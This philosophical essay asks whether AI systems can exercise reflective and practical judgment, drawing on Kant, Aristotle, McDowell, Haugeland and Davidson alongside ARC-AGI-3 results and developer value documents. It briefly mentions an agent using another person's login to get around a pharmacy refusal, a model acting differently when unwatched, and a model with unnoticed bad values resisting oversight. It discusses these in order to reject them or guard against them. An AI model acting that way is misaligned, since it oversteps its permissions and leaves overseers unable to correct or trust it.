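In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguishes two ways of using the power of judgment, in a passage quoted in Ginsborg's *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006). If we already have the universal (a rule, principle or law) and bring the particular under it, as in the discussion so far, our judgment is determining. If we have only the particular and must find a universal for it, our judgment is reflecting.

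Withholding penicillin because of the bracelet is a determining judgment. Suppose instead that four patients on the ward develop the same rash, and none of them has taken a drug they are allergic to. A nurse notices that all four had their dressings changed by staff wearing a new brand of glove, and begins to think of the rashes as cases of one thing, a reaction to the gloves. The nurse started with the rashes and had to find the concept that covered them.

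There can't be a complete set of rules for doing this, because if there were, the nurse would only have to apply them, and the judgment would be determining after all. Kant instead offers the principle that we should assume nature is orderly in a way that suits our minds, so that looking for laws is worthwhile.

Scholars disagree about how the two kinds of judgment are related and whether the distinction was already present in the first *Critique*. Dunn attributes to Béatrice Longuenesse the prominent view that reflecting judgment aims mainly at producing concepts that we can then use for knowledge. Dunn objects that this view makes any reflection that ends without a concept a failure. Kant's leading example of such reflection is the experience of beauty, which depends on feeling and in which the mind keeps working on a thing without classifying it. If Dunn is right, a test of whether a system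 can discover rules covers only part of reflecting judgment, though it is the most important part for the question of whether machines are limited to the rules people give them.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test that comes close to this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games, called environments, played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit its moves. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and relied only on things that most people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist and bounce. Evans's Apperception Engine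 had also inferred hidden rules from a few observations, but it was given those observations, whereas the player here has to act to get any.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions to complete a level and the system takes a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation states that humans can solve every environment, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it on first sight. It also checked that random play would hardly ever complete a level.

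When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. The squaring used in scoring makes low scores lower, but it does not explain a score that low, because in an environment with five levels, completing just the first as efficiently as a person would have earned almost 7 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, ARC Prize recalls that it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even where it succeeded. But in the more favourable of two test setups, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

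| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 percent. The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that they fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With these memory features switched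 on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The gap between the two setups' scores therefore probably reflects how well a model keeps track of what it has worked out more than whether it can work it out. A person who forgot every thought between moves would do badly too. But ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should manage with its own notes, and the standard setup allows a like-for-like comparison between companies.

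The records of play reveal more about judgment than the totals do. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the objects in each game and how they affected one another, and used it to plan. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is much like moving from particular cases to a rule, applying the rule, and revising it when a case doesn't fit. It is therefore no longer true that machines only apply rules people have given them.

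It is harder to be sure how new the games were to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation believes developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. One sign was that Gemini 3, while solving such puzzles, used the tests' numerical code for colours even though its prompt had never mentioned it. For the third test, the foundation kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. That makes memorized solutions unlikely, but a company could still generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, which would leave the model less to discover in a new game.

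People can also do some of the judging in advance by building a procedure around the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues did this in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, with software they named Schema, after Kant's term. Schema has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects and which properties matter, then write the game's rules as a program and test them. The team reports a score of 99 percent on the easier public games. The models found each game's rules using a method that Zeng and colleagues had supplied.

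The games also remove most of the problem of relevance. Everything that matters is in the 4,096 coloured cells or the history of earlier moves, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the level ends when the player has won. Kant's inquirer has to assume that nature is orderly enough to understand, but the designers of the games have guaranteed that order. The nurse with four unexplained rashes has no such guarantee. The cause could be the gloves or the laundry, or the rashes could be a coincidence, and no signal will confirm the right answer.

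In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of LLMs, welcomed the model's symbolic descriptions of the games but called their robustness the key open question, and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Early reports on the model's successor give these concerns some support. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what its user wanted. This is one writer's assessment and not a measurement, but it concerns a model that had just inferred the unstated goal of every game in the test.

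## What is practical judgment, and can a machine be taught it?

Someone can be good at mathematics without having good practical judgment, which is judgment about what to do. Aristotle observed in the fourth century BC that young people can become excellent at geometry, but that nobody expects a young person to have practical wisdom, his term for practical judgment at its best. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have a similar profile. It solved every game in a hard reasoning test but, by one account, struggled to work out what its user wanted. Aristotle thought the young lack practical wisdom because it takes experience. A machine might be able to gain it through experience too, and several companies are now trying to make that happen.

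### Aristotle on practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as a true and reasoned disposition to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. He distinguishes it from scientific knowledge because he thinks scientific knowledge concerns things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. He also distinguishes it from technical skill by comparing deliberate mistakes with accidental ones. Someone who misspells a word on purpose is a better speller than someone who does it by accident, but a nurse who treats a patient badly on purpose has less practical wisdom than one who does it by accident.

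Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light won't make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is good for you probably will. Deliberation can go wrong at either level. We might wrongly believe that heavy water is bad to drink, or that the water in front of us is heavy. Aristotle compares grasping the particular to perception. He therefore advises listening to what older and experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because experience has taught them to see situations correctly.

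He also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness is admirable if the goal is good and villainy if it isn't. A nurse who steals morphine may be good at noticing when the cupboard is unlocked and who is likely to check it. For Aristotle, this nurse is clever but not practically wise, because having the right goals requires good character. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. Nor can anyone be fully good without practical wisdom. Aristotle compares good impulses alone to a strong body without sight, which falls harder when it stumbles.

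Many people would say that a general fighting an unjust war can have excellent judgment. This is reasonable if they mean what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve a goal whether it is good or bad. The distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom matters for AI because most tests of AI systems set a target and measure how well the system hits it.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from understanding (*synesis*), which judges practical matters but doesn't issue commands. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics to physicians, needed at most something like understanding, but an AI agent that cancels a drug order itself would need more.

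### Why a list of principles is not enough

In a 1979 paper, "Virtue and Reason", the philosopher John McDowell developed Aristotle's view into an argument about rules. A kind person, he says, is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in each situation, and this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. He denies that this knowledge must consist of principles from which the person could deduce what to do once the facts were clear. In a passage that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) quotes, he takes from Aristotle the point that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". However subtle a code is, he argues, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. This needn't mean that we have changed our minds, because the code may never have captured what we thought.

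The principle that nurses should tell patients the truth about their condition might need an exception for patients who have asked not to know. But if one of these patients is about to sign away a house because they assume they have years to live, we need an exception to that exception, and other cases will require more.

McDowell argues that a kind person's decisions are not mere whims, even if no principle guides them. He draws on Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who goes wrong after 1000 when adding 2. Even in arithmetic there is a right way to go on, though no formula guarantees that a person will follow it, and McDowell thinks it is a prejudice to demand more of ethics. Virtuous people instead see situations in a way that makes some facts stand out. A nurse may know that a patient is frightened, that the shift ends in ten minutes and that a form is incomplete. To a kind nurse the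 fear stands out, and McDowell thinks it can silence the other considerations instead of merely outweighing them.

McDowell's case rests largely on our experience of codes and their exceptions, so it doesn't prove that every possible code, however long, would fail. But philosophers who don't follow Aristotle also support the more modest claim that applying moral principles takes judgment. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, accepted that any rules of conduct we frame will need exceptions.

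### An argument against moral machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used McDowell's view against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human control. Their 2015 paper, "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons", contains two arguments. The first goes as follows:

1. Nobody can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a list of principles.
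2. Machines run on codes, so a machine could make moral judgments only if somebody could codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, machines cannot make moral judgments.

The second argument is meant to work even if the first one fails:

1. Suppose that a machine's moral decisions were just as good as a person's.
2. The machine still could not act for the right reasons.
3. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
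4. Therefore, there is a moral objection to leaving these decisions to the machine.

Purves and colleagues wanted objections that better technology could not remove. They say their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

The first argument confuses two meanings of "code". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition on which morality is codifiable if universal rules could capture it and a "morally uneducated person could competently apply" them in any situation. A machine's code, by contrast, is a set of exact instructions for a processor. A neural network's weights are part of its code in this sense, but they are no use as a moral handbook, since nobody could read billions of numbers and work out what to tell a dying patient. So even if McDowell is right that there is no such handbook, a machine may still be able to make moral judgments.

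Purves and colleagues spent little time defending the premise about machines, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions noted in 2015. The blog also noted that machine learning might get around the premise, because programmers could have a machine draw its own conclusions from a large set of cases without writing any moral principles. Saving the premise would require claiming that no computation of any kind could match good moral judgment. McDowell never argued for that claim, and it would imply that human brains do something no computer could even imitate.

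Some writers on machine ethics go further and treat learning as the natural route to practical wisdom. Aristotle held that practical wisdom comes from experience, and *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) takes this to mean that developers can't program it in advance and a machine would have to learn it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes practical wisdom as a skill that improves with practice, and reports that this emphasis on learning has led several researchers to connect virtue ethics with neural networks.

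It is less clear that training gives a machine the right sort of experience. Aristotle says that young people lack conviction about matters that depend on experience and "merely use the proper language". That description also fits a system that has read about millions of patients but never treated one. Later training is closer to practice, because the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. But Aristotle thought that people become good by doing good things and coming to enjoy them, whereas a model becomes better at whatever its trainers reward, so careless scoring may produce cleverness rather than practical judgment.

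### Acting for the right reasons

Learning from examples doesn't answer the second argument. Purves and colleagues support it by describing a racist who joins an army to kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but kills only legitimate targets. They also describe a sociopath who is completely unmoved by moral reasons. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if they never broke a rule. Purves and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would be like the sociopath. Acting for a reason requires something like a belief or a desire about it, and they hold that machines have neither.

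This last step assumes an answer to whether machines can take anything to be true, so it can't be evidence for that answer. If machines do lack such attitudes, how much this matters is a separate question. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. Preferring the soldier seems perverse. Young's *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Purves and colleagues allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

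Whether or not machines have beliefs, even someone interested only in results should want to know what a system's decisions depend on. Suppose one system withholds penicillin because the patient is allergic, and another because the patient's bracelet is red. Both make the same decision today, but tomorrow a doctor orders amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin, for an allergic patient whose bracelet has fallen off. The first system can still withhold the drug if it has the patient's history, but the second will not.

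### What developers say they want

Companies that train AI models now have to choose between giving them rules and giving them judgment, a choice that until recently almost only philosophers discussed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It acknowledges that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, make violations easier to spot, and don't require anyone to trust the model's good sense. But rules can't anticipate everything, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, and tries to explain the rules it does impose.

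Askell and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, Claude is very capable, and people let experienced professionals use their judgment instead of making them follow a checklist. Second, teaching a model a rule for one situation could affect its behaviour in many others. If developers teach a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, the model might also learn that it is the sort of thing that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

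Anthropic keeps strict rules where mistakes would be catastrophic. One of these "hard constraints" is that Claude must never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, counted seven such constraints, alongside at least fourteen values that Claude has to weigh against each other in no fixed order. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), he calls the approach Aristotelian to its core.

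Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires doing so. Aristotle's practically wise person has no need of such a restriction, but Askell and colleagues justify it by saying that training is imperfect and may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. Aristotle held that vice distorts a person's view of what to aim at, so people with bad character tend to be confident in the wrong things. On his account, then, it makes sense not to rely on an agent's confidence until one knows something about its character.

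OpenAI gives rules a larger role. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has a "chain of command" that settles whose instructions take priority, with some rules that neither users nor developers can override. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters. It adds that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that in ethics intelligence "alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". This arguably resembles Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom.

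In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still considers these values principles of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He quotes a passage on two ways a model can fail. It can follow instructions only literally, which makes it useless in cases nobody foresaw, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants and replace their judgment with its own. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is about to send an angry email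 and might regret it. The model can raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision.

Microsoft puts more weight on restraint. It released a 37-page draft code in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that under the draft a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For instance, if a pharmacy system refused an order without a doctor's approval, an agent would have to leave the order unplaced instead of using someone else's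 login. Even this takes some judgment, because the agent would have to recognize that phoning the doctor to ask for approval is not a workaround.

### From the document to the model

These documents are evidence of what the companies want, and the companies are fairly open that their models may not match it. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality". OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes, like the system that looked for red bracelets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI stated that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision and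 that it was exploring new training methods.

A written constitution also can't guarantee that a model will interpret it as intended. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that an agent's character shows in how it interprets its rules, so adding more rules can't give it a good character. Anthropic tries to get around this by using the constitution to produce examples. It says that Claude writes conversations to which the constitution is relevant, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses, and that the company can train later models on all of this. This is more like an upbringing than a rulebook, but its quality depends on the model providing it, which could pass on a blind spot to its successors.

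The choice of examples matters too. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach what to do when considerations conflict. A student nurse who had seen only easy cases would have the same problem. Rozenshtein writes that "no one knows" how to train phronesis, or practical wisdom, and nobody has a proven method for producing it in a machine.

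### Do truths about values fit together?

Training can't cover every situation, so a model has to fill the gaps. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has suggested that this is possible because all true things are connected in a "web of truth", and lies don't fit into it. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that relying on these connections may work for geography but not for ethics.

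He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how the web helps. A three-by-three grid has one x in it, in the left-hand square of the middle row. If we know only that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can work out without being told that it isn't in the right-hand column. Truths of this kind support each other, so a learner can recover missing ones. A learner can also catch mistakes, as a detective does when a false alibi eventually contradicts a known fact.

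For ethics, Queloz draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which can conflict and have no common unit of measurement. Suppose a dying patient asks whether the treatment is working. Honesty requires the nurse to say no, but kindness may require not saying so tonight. The nurse's beliefs about what each value requires may both be true, whereas if someone believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that it is east of Prague, one belief is wrong and must be given up. Whichever belief the nurse acts on, the other still has force, so the nurse will feel regret and may have reason to apologize or make amends. On this view, a developer who removed contradictions from the training data to make it more accurate would be removing part of what the model needed to learn.

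The argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they think all values are forms of one value. But even if pluralism is true, people also lack a system of values from which to fill the gaps, and some still become practically wise, which is roughly McDowell's point about the virtuous person. Queloz also grants that values without a common unit can still be compared, and that there can be good reasons to rank one above another in a given situation. If so, the right ranking depends on features of the situation, and a learner might pick up this dependence from many cases without deducing it. Children and LLMs, for example, both learn that the past tense of "go" is "went", even though nothing else in English implies it.

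The comparison also shows that part of Queloz's argument still holds. Nobody could guess "went" without having come across it, so a learner with no system to rely on needs very wide experience and may fail when a situation is really new. Its mistakes are also harder to catch than a factual error, such as a false belief about where Paris is, which will sooner or later contradict a map. A model that has learned to put politeness above honesty may never contradict anything. These are reasons to expect slow and uneven progress, but they don't show that a machine can't learn practical judgment.

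Queloz also makes an argument about who should decide. He discusses Kaleido, a model that takes a description of a situation, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, and generates a hundred considerations that might bear on it. It then filters them and scores each one for relevance. Because its training data came from an earlier model, GPT-4, the score is close to a prediction of what GPT-4 would have mentioned. Queloz accepts that a better model might reliably predict what a particular user would find relevant. But he argues that someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting would still have to settle what matters most to them, and that nobody else can do that for them.

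This seems right, but it applies to human advisers as well. Suppose the best remaining antibiotic may damage a patient's hearing, and the patient is a violinist. An experienced doctor might predict correctly that the patient will refuse it, but should still ask. The example gives a reason not to let machines make certain decisions for people, which is also what OpenAI says about the angry email, but it doesn't show that a machine's advice involves no judgment. It's also not obvious that tailoring the adviser to each user would help. Leuenberger (2025) opposed this in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a commentary on Queloz's paper. Queloz (2025) responded in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that the unsystematic nature of values counts against personalized advisers but limits general ones too.

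### Testing for more than the right answer

Queloz cites a 2025 experiment in which people rated moral advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. These ratings measure people's impressions of the advice, and a fluent writer can make a bad argument sound thoughtful. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones, and may miss the moral reasoning that a model would need in real use.

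In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a different goal in the journal *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Their example of why this matters is a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants, according to a report from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, works. The researchers write that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They also expect it to help the public trust a system by showing how and why it responds as it does.

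The proposal lets researchers investigate part of the dispute about right reasons. A model might match a transplant committee's past decisions almost perfectly by using patients' postcodes, if postcode happened to correlate with how ill the patients were. To check for this, testers could change only the postcode, then only the severity of the illness. A competent model's answer should stay the same in the first test and may well change in the second. Testers can run these tests without deciding whether the model has beliefs, or whether it would have to care about the patients to judge.

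Such a test is better at detecting ignorance than bad character. The nurse who steals morphine knows which considerations are morally relevant, and could give an examiner the right answers with right-sounding reasons. To tell this nurse from a good one, the hospital would have to see what each does when the cupboard is unlocked and nobody seems to be checking.

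## Does judgment require commitment to a world that can prove one wrong?

A hospital can find out that an AI agent cancelled the wrong drug order without finding out whether the agent made a mistake. A printed sign can be wrong too, but signs don't make mistakes. There are at least four ways for something to be wrong, and each asks more of it than the last:

1. People can read it as saying something false. If a chart lists no allergies for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, the chart is wrong, but only because the staff use charts to record facts about patients.
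2. It can fail in a function for which evolution, learning or training selected it. A penicillin allergy is itself an error of this kind. The immune system evolved to attack dangerous invaders, and in an allergic patient it attacks a harmless drug, which is a failure whether or not anyone describes it as one.
3. It can detect a conflict and correct itself. A blood-pressure monitor might reject an implausible reading, for example, and take another.
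4. It can hold itself to standards, and repair or abandon its whole practice if the world will not fit them. Suppose that patients at a clinic keep testing positive for penicillin allergy and then taking penicillin without harm. A good doctor doesn't just file both results. The doctor checks the samples, then the test, and gives up the test if nothing else removes the conflict.

This list is only a way of comparing the philosophers below. None of them drew it up, and some would dispute its order. Nobody thinks the chart judges the patient to have no allergies, and hardly anybody thinks the immune system judges penicillin to be dangerous. The philosophers disagree about what judgment requires beyond what the chart and the immune system do.

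### How could everyone be wrong?

John Haugeland gave the most demanding answer in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his 1998 book *Having Thought*. He wanted to explain how thought can be about objects, meaning things that are as they are regardless of what anyone says about them. He wrote that any such explanation has "a fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something (quoted in Henry Jackman, *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*).

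Greetings are not objects in this sense. A visitor who bows where everybody else shakes hands may be greeting people wrongly, but a whole society can't be wrong about its own greeting. If everyone started to bow, bowing would be the greeting. Allergies are different, because every doctor could agree that a patient is not allergic and the patient could still collapse after the injection. A community's customs can explain how one member gets something wrong, as Wittgenstein's pupil does, but they can't explain how the whole community could be wrong about an allergy.

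Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, gives the example of a seventeenth-century English speaker who lists whales among the fish. She uses both words as her neighbours do, but she misclassifies whales according to modern biology. In Haugeland's terms, she performs properly, but the result is incorrect.

Haugeland explains how this is possible by distinguishing two kinds of skill, with chess as his first example. Mundane skills are abilities to recognize and handle things, such as picking out a rook, moving it and seeing that a row of squares is straight. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether something meets the standards for things of its kind, such as the standard that rooks move only in straight lines. These standards determine what counts as a rook. Each kind of skill depends on the other, because nobody could tell whether a rook had moved legally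 without being able to recognize it, and there would be no rooks to recognize without the standards.

The standards have to forbid something that people would notice if it happened. A chess player would recognize a rook moving diagonally, although the rules allow no such move. Haugeland calls the conceivable things that are ruled out the "excluded zone". If the standards ruled out nothing conceivable, no observation could count against them, and if things they ruled out kept happening, they would not fit the world. People who adopt standards therefore risk failure, which is why Haugeland considers it an achievement to find standards that work.

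### The deer that turned out to be a cow

Jackman illustrates the argument with someone who sees an animal across a field and takes it for a deer. Close up, the animal is plainly a cow. We would say that the first identification was a mistake, but it is hard to say why. If this person regularly responds to distant cows with "deer", perhaps they use the word to mean "deer or distant cow", in which case they were right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in that definition.

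Haugeland holds that two mundane findings are never incompatible by themselves. Someone who sees a caterpillar one week and a butterfly the next doesn't conclude that the caterpillar was a mistake. For the walker's two findings to conflict, a third item is needed:

- That animal is a deer.
- That same animal is a cow.
- Deer do not turn into cows.

Only someone who holds the third has a reason to think something has gone wrong. Further findings can then settle what went wrong. If the animal moos, has an udder and looks like a cow from every side, these findings "gang up", as Haugeland puts it, on the isolated sighting of a deer. They can do so because the standard rules out some combinations.

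Commitment matters when the walker has to choose which of the three statements to give up, because they can't all be true and logic doesn't determine the choice. The walker could keep both findings and conclude that deer sometimes turn into cows. Anyone who did this whenever a conflict arose would never have to withdraw a finding, and Haugeland says that testing would then be "a farce". Evans's Apperception Engine has constraints much like Haugeland's standards, but in its basic form it can't reject a reading. If it received "deer" and then "cow", it would have to look for a theory in which deer become cows.

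A walker who stubbornly explained away every possible exception would do no better, since the animals would still have no bearing on the judgment. Haugeland asks for resilience, which means holding on to the standard long enough to look again and check one's eyesight, and then, if the trouble persists, being ready to repair one's skills or the standards themselves. If no repair works, one has to give up the practice. He calls this existential commitment, a persistent way of dealing with things rather than an agreement with other people to follow the rules. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland called responsibility the defining feature of human intelligence, and counted giving up a theory that doesn't fit observation as part of it.

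So Haugeland holds that any thought about objects, and therefore any judgment about them, requires being able to be wrong in the fourth way. Cantwell Smith later built on this requirement to argue that computers only reckon.

### Can the standards themselves be mistaken?

Jackman accepts that objectivity needs standards as well as recognition, but objects that Haugeland protects the standards too much. On Haugeland's account, when findings conflict, we use the standard to judge them incompatible but never suspect the standard itself. Haugeland says that to change a constitutive skill is "to change the game itself", so a standard can prove unworkable but never false.

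Haugeland's account fits chess better than it fits cats. Jackman borrows a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which all the things we call cats turn out to have always been robots. If being an animal is one of the standards for being a cat, Haugeland seems committed to saying that cats never existed. Most people would probably say that cats do exist and that we had been badly wrong about them. The problem is worse for science. If the objects of Aristotle's physics depended on standards that turned out not to work, then Aristotelian physicists were talking about nothing, rather than making mistakes about falling stones.

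Haugeland's account also has difficulty with inconsistent beliefs. He treats rationality as a standard that something must meet to count as a belief, so irrational beliefs would be like illegal chess moves, conceivable but impossible. Yet almost everybody has some inconsistent beliefs. Jackman proposes that findings and standards can correct each other, with neither beyond doubt. The walker will usually have reason to doubt the distant sighting, but enough well-documented transformations would show that the claim that deer never turn into cows had always been false.

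Haugeland has a partial answer. He says that constitutive skills are open to repair, and that outside games the main challenge may be to find out whether there is a workable "game" at all. That depends on the objects, since a practice can fail because they don't behave as its standards require. An unworkable practice is then wrong about the world in a way, even if Haugeland won't call it false. He could also deny that every firm belief about cats is a standard for being a cat. Perhaps the standard is only that nothing is both a living animal and a machine. Discovering gears inside cats would then refute the earlier finding that cats are alive, but it wouldn't show that there are no cats. But this reply requires a way to tell standards from firm beliefs, and Jackman doubts that there is a sharp line between them.

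Haugeland and Jackman disagree about whether to call an abandoned standard false. This matters less for machines than for cats, because on either view a system must keep a general standard when one observation contradicts it and give it up if the contradictions continue.

### Davidson on the idea of a mistake

The walker discovered the mistake alone. Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have the idea of a mistake without other people. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discusses a dog, from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, that chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog, which hasn't noticed, barks up the oak. It is natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson thinks this is at best a convenient way to predict what the dog will do. His argument has three steps:

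1. To have a belief, one needs the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, one needs to understand that a belief can be false, and so that how things are may differ from how one takes them to be.
3. Only creatures that communicate in language can understand this.

He supports the first step with the example of surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, I must not only stop expecting a coin but also notice the contrast between what I believed and what I found, which means thinking of the earlier belief as false.

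The third step rests on what Davidson calls triangulation. A person fixed to one spot could tell in which direction a thing lay, but would need a second line of sight to work out how far away it was. He thinks that something similar is needed to fix what a thought is about. When a child says "cow", the cause might be the cow, the light reaching the child's eyes, or anything else along the chain between them. If an adult also responds to the cow, and each responds to the other's response, the two lines meet at the animal. When their responses differ, and one says "deer" and the other "cow", it becomes possible to think that one of them is wrong.

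Davidson admitted that he couldn't prove that language is the only way to get the concept of objective truth, but he saw no other way. The case of the deer suggests one, since walking across the field gives a single person two lines of sight. Davidson could reply that the walker treats the second look as a correction only because they have learned from other people what a correction is. People may learn it that way, but that wouldn't show there is no other way to learn it.

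The first step is also open to doubt. Three-year-olds can tell you where their toys are, and look for them there. But in a well-known test, someone moves a toy while its owner is out of the room, and most three-year-olds predict that the owner will look in the new place. They seem not to understand that the owner's belief is false. Some experiments that don't require children to answer questions suggest that they understand this earlier, so the evidence is mixed. Still, it would be odd to wait until researchers settle this question before accepting that a child believes the toy is in the box.

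Davidson's account requires more than the ability to correct oneself, because a blood-pressure monitor can take a second reading without any idea that the first was false. It doesn't require Haugeland's readiness to abandon a practice. The account is hard to apply to a chatbot. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed answers, Davidson objected that typed answers don't reveal how a machine's words connect with things. The two speakers in a text conversation have no object, such as a cow, that both can see. An agent with a camera on a hospital ward would come closer, since the agent and a nurse could both respond to the same bracelet and the nurse could correct the agent. But this might still not give the agent the idea of a mistake. An LLM can define "mistake" well, but it could have learned to do so from definitions in its training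 text.

### Burge on what animals and infants can do

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues against a family of views that includes Davidson's. According to these views, a creature can represent an objective world only if it can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible, such as the difference between how things seem and how they are. Burge replies that the science of perception has found that much simpler creatures can represent an objective world.

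Burge's main evidence is perceptual constancy. As a door swings open, its image on the eye changes from a rectangle to a narrowing trapezoid, yet we see a door that keeps its shape. The visual system separates the door's own shape from the effects of the viewing angle. Constancies of size, shape, distance and colour are common among animals, and Burge thinks even some insects and spiders have them. Human infants also keep track of objects that pass behind a screen. A spider can be wrong even though it has no concept of error, for instance if the light makes its prey look nearer than it is.

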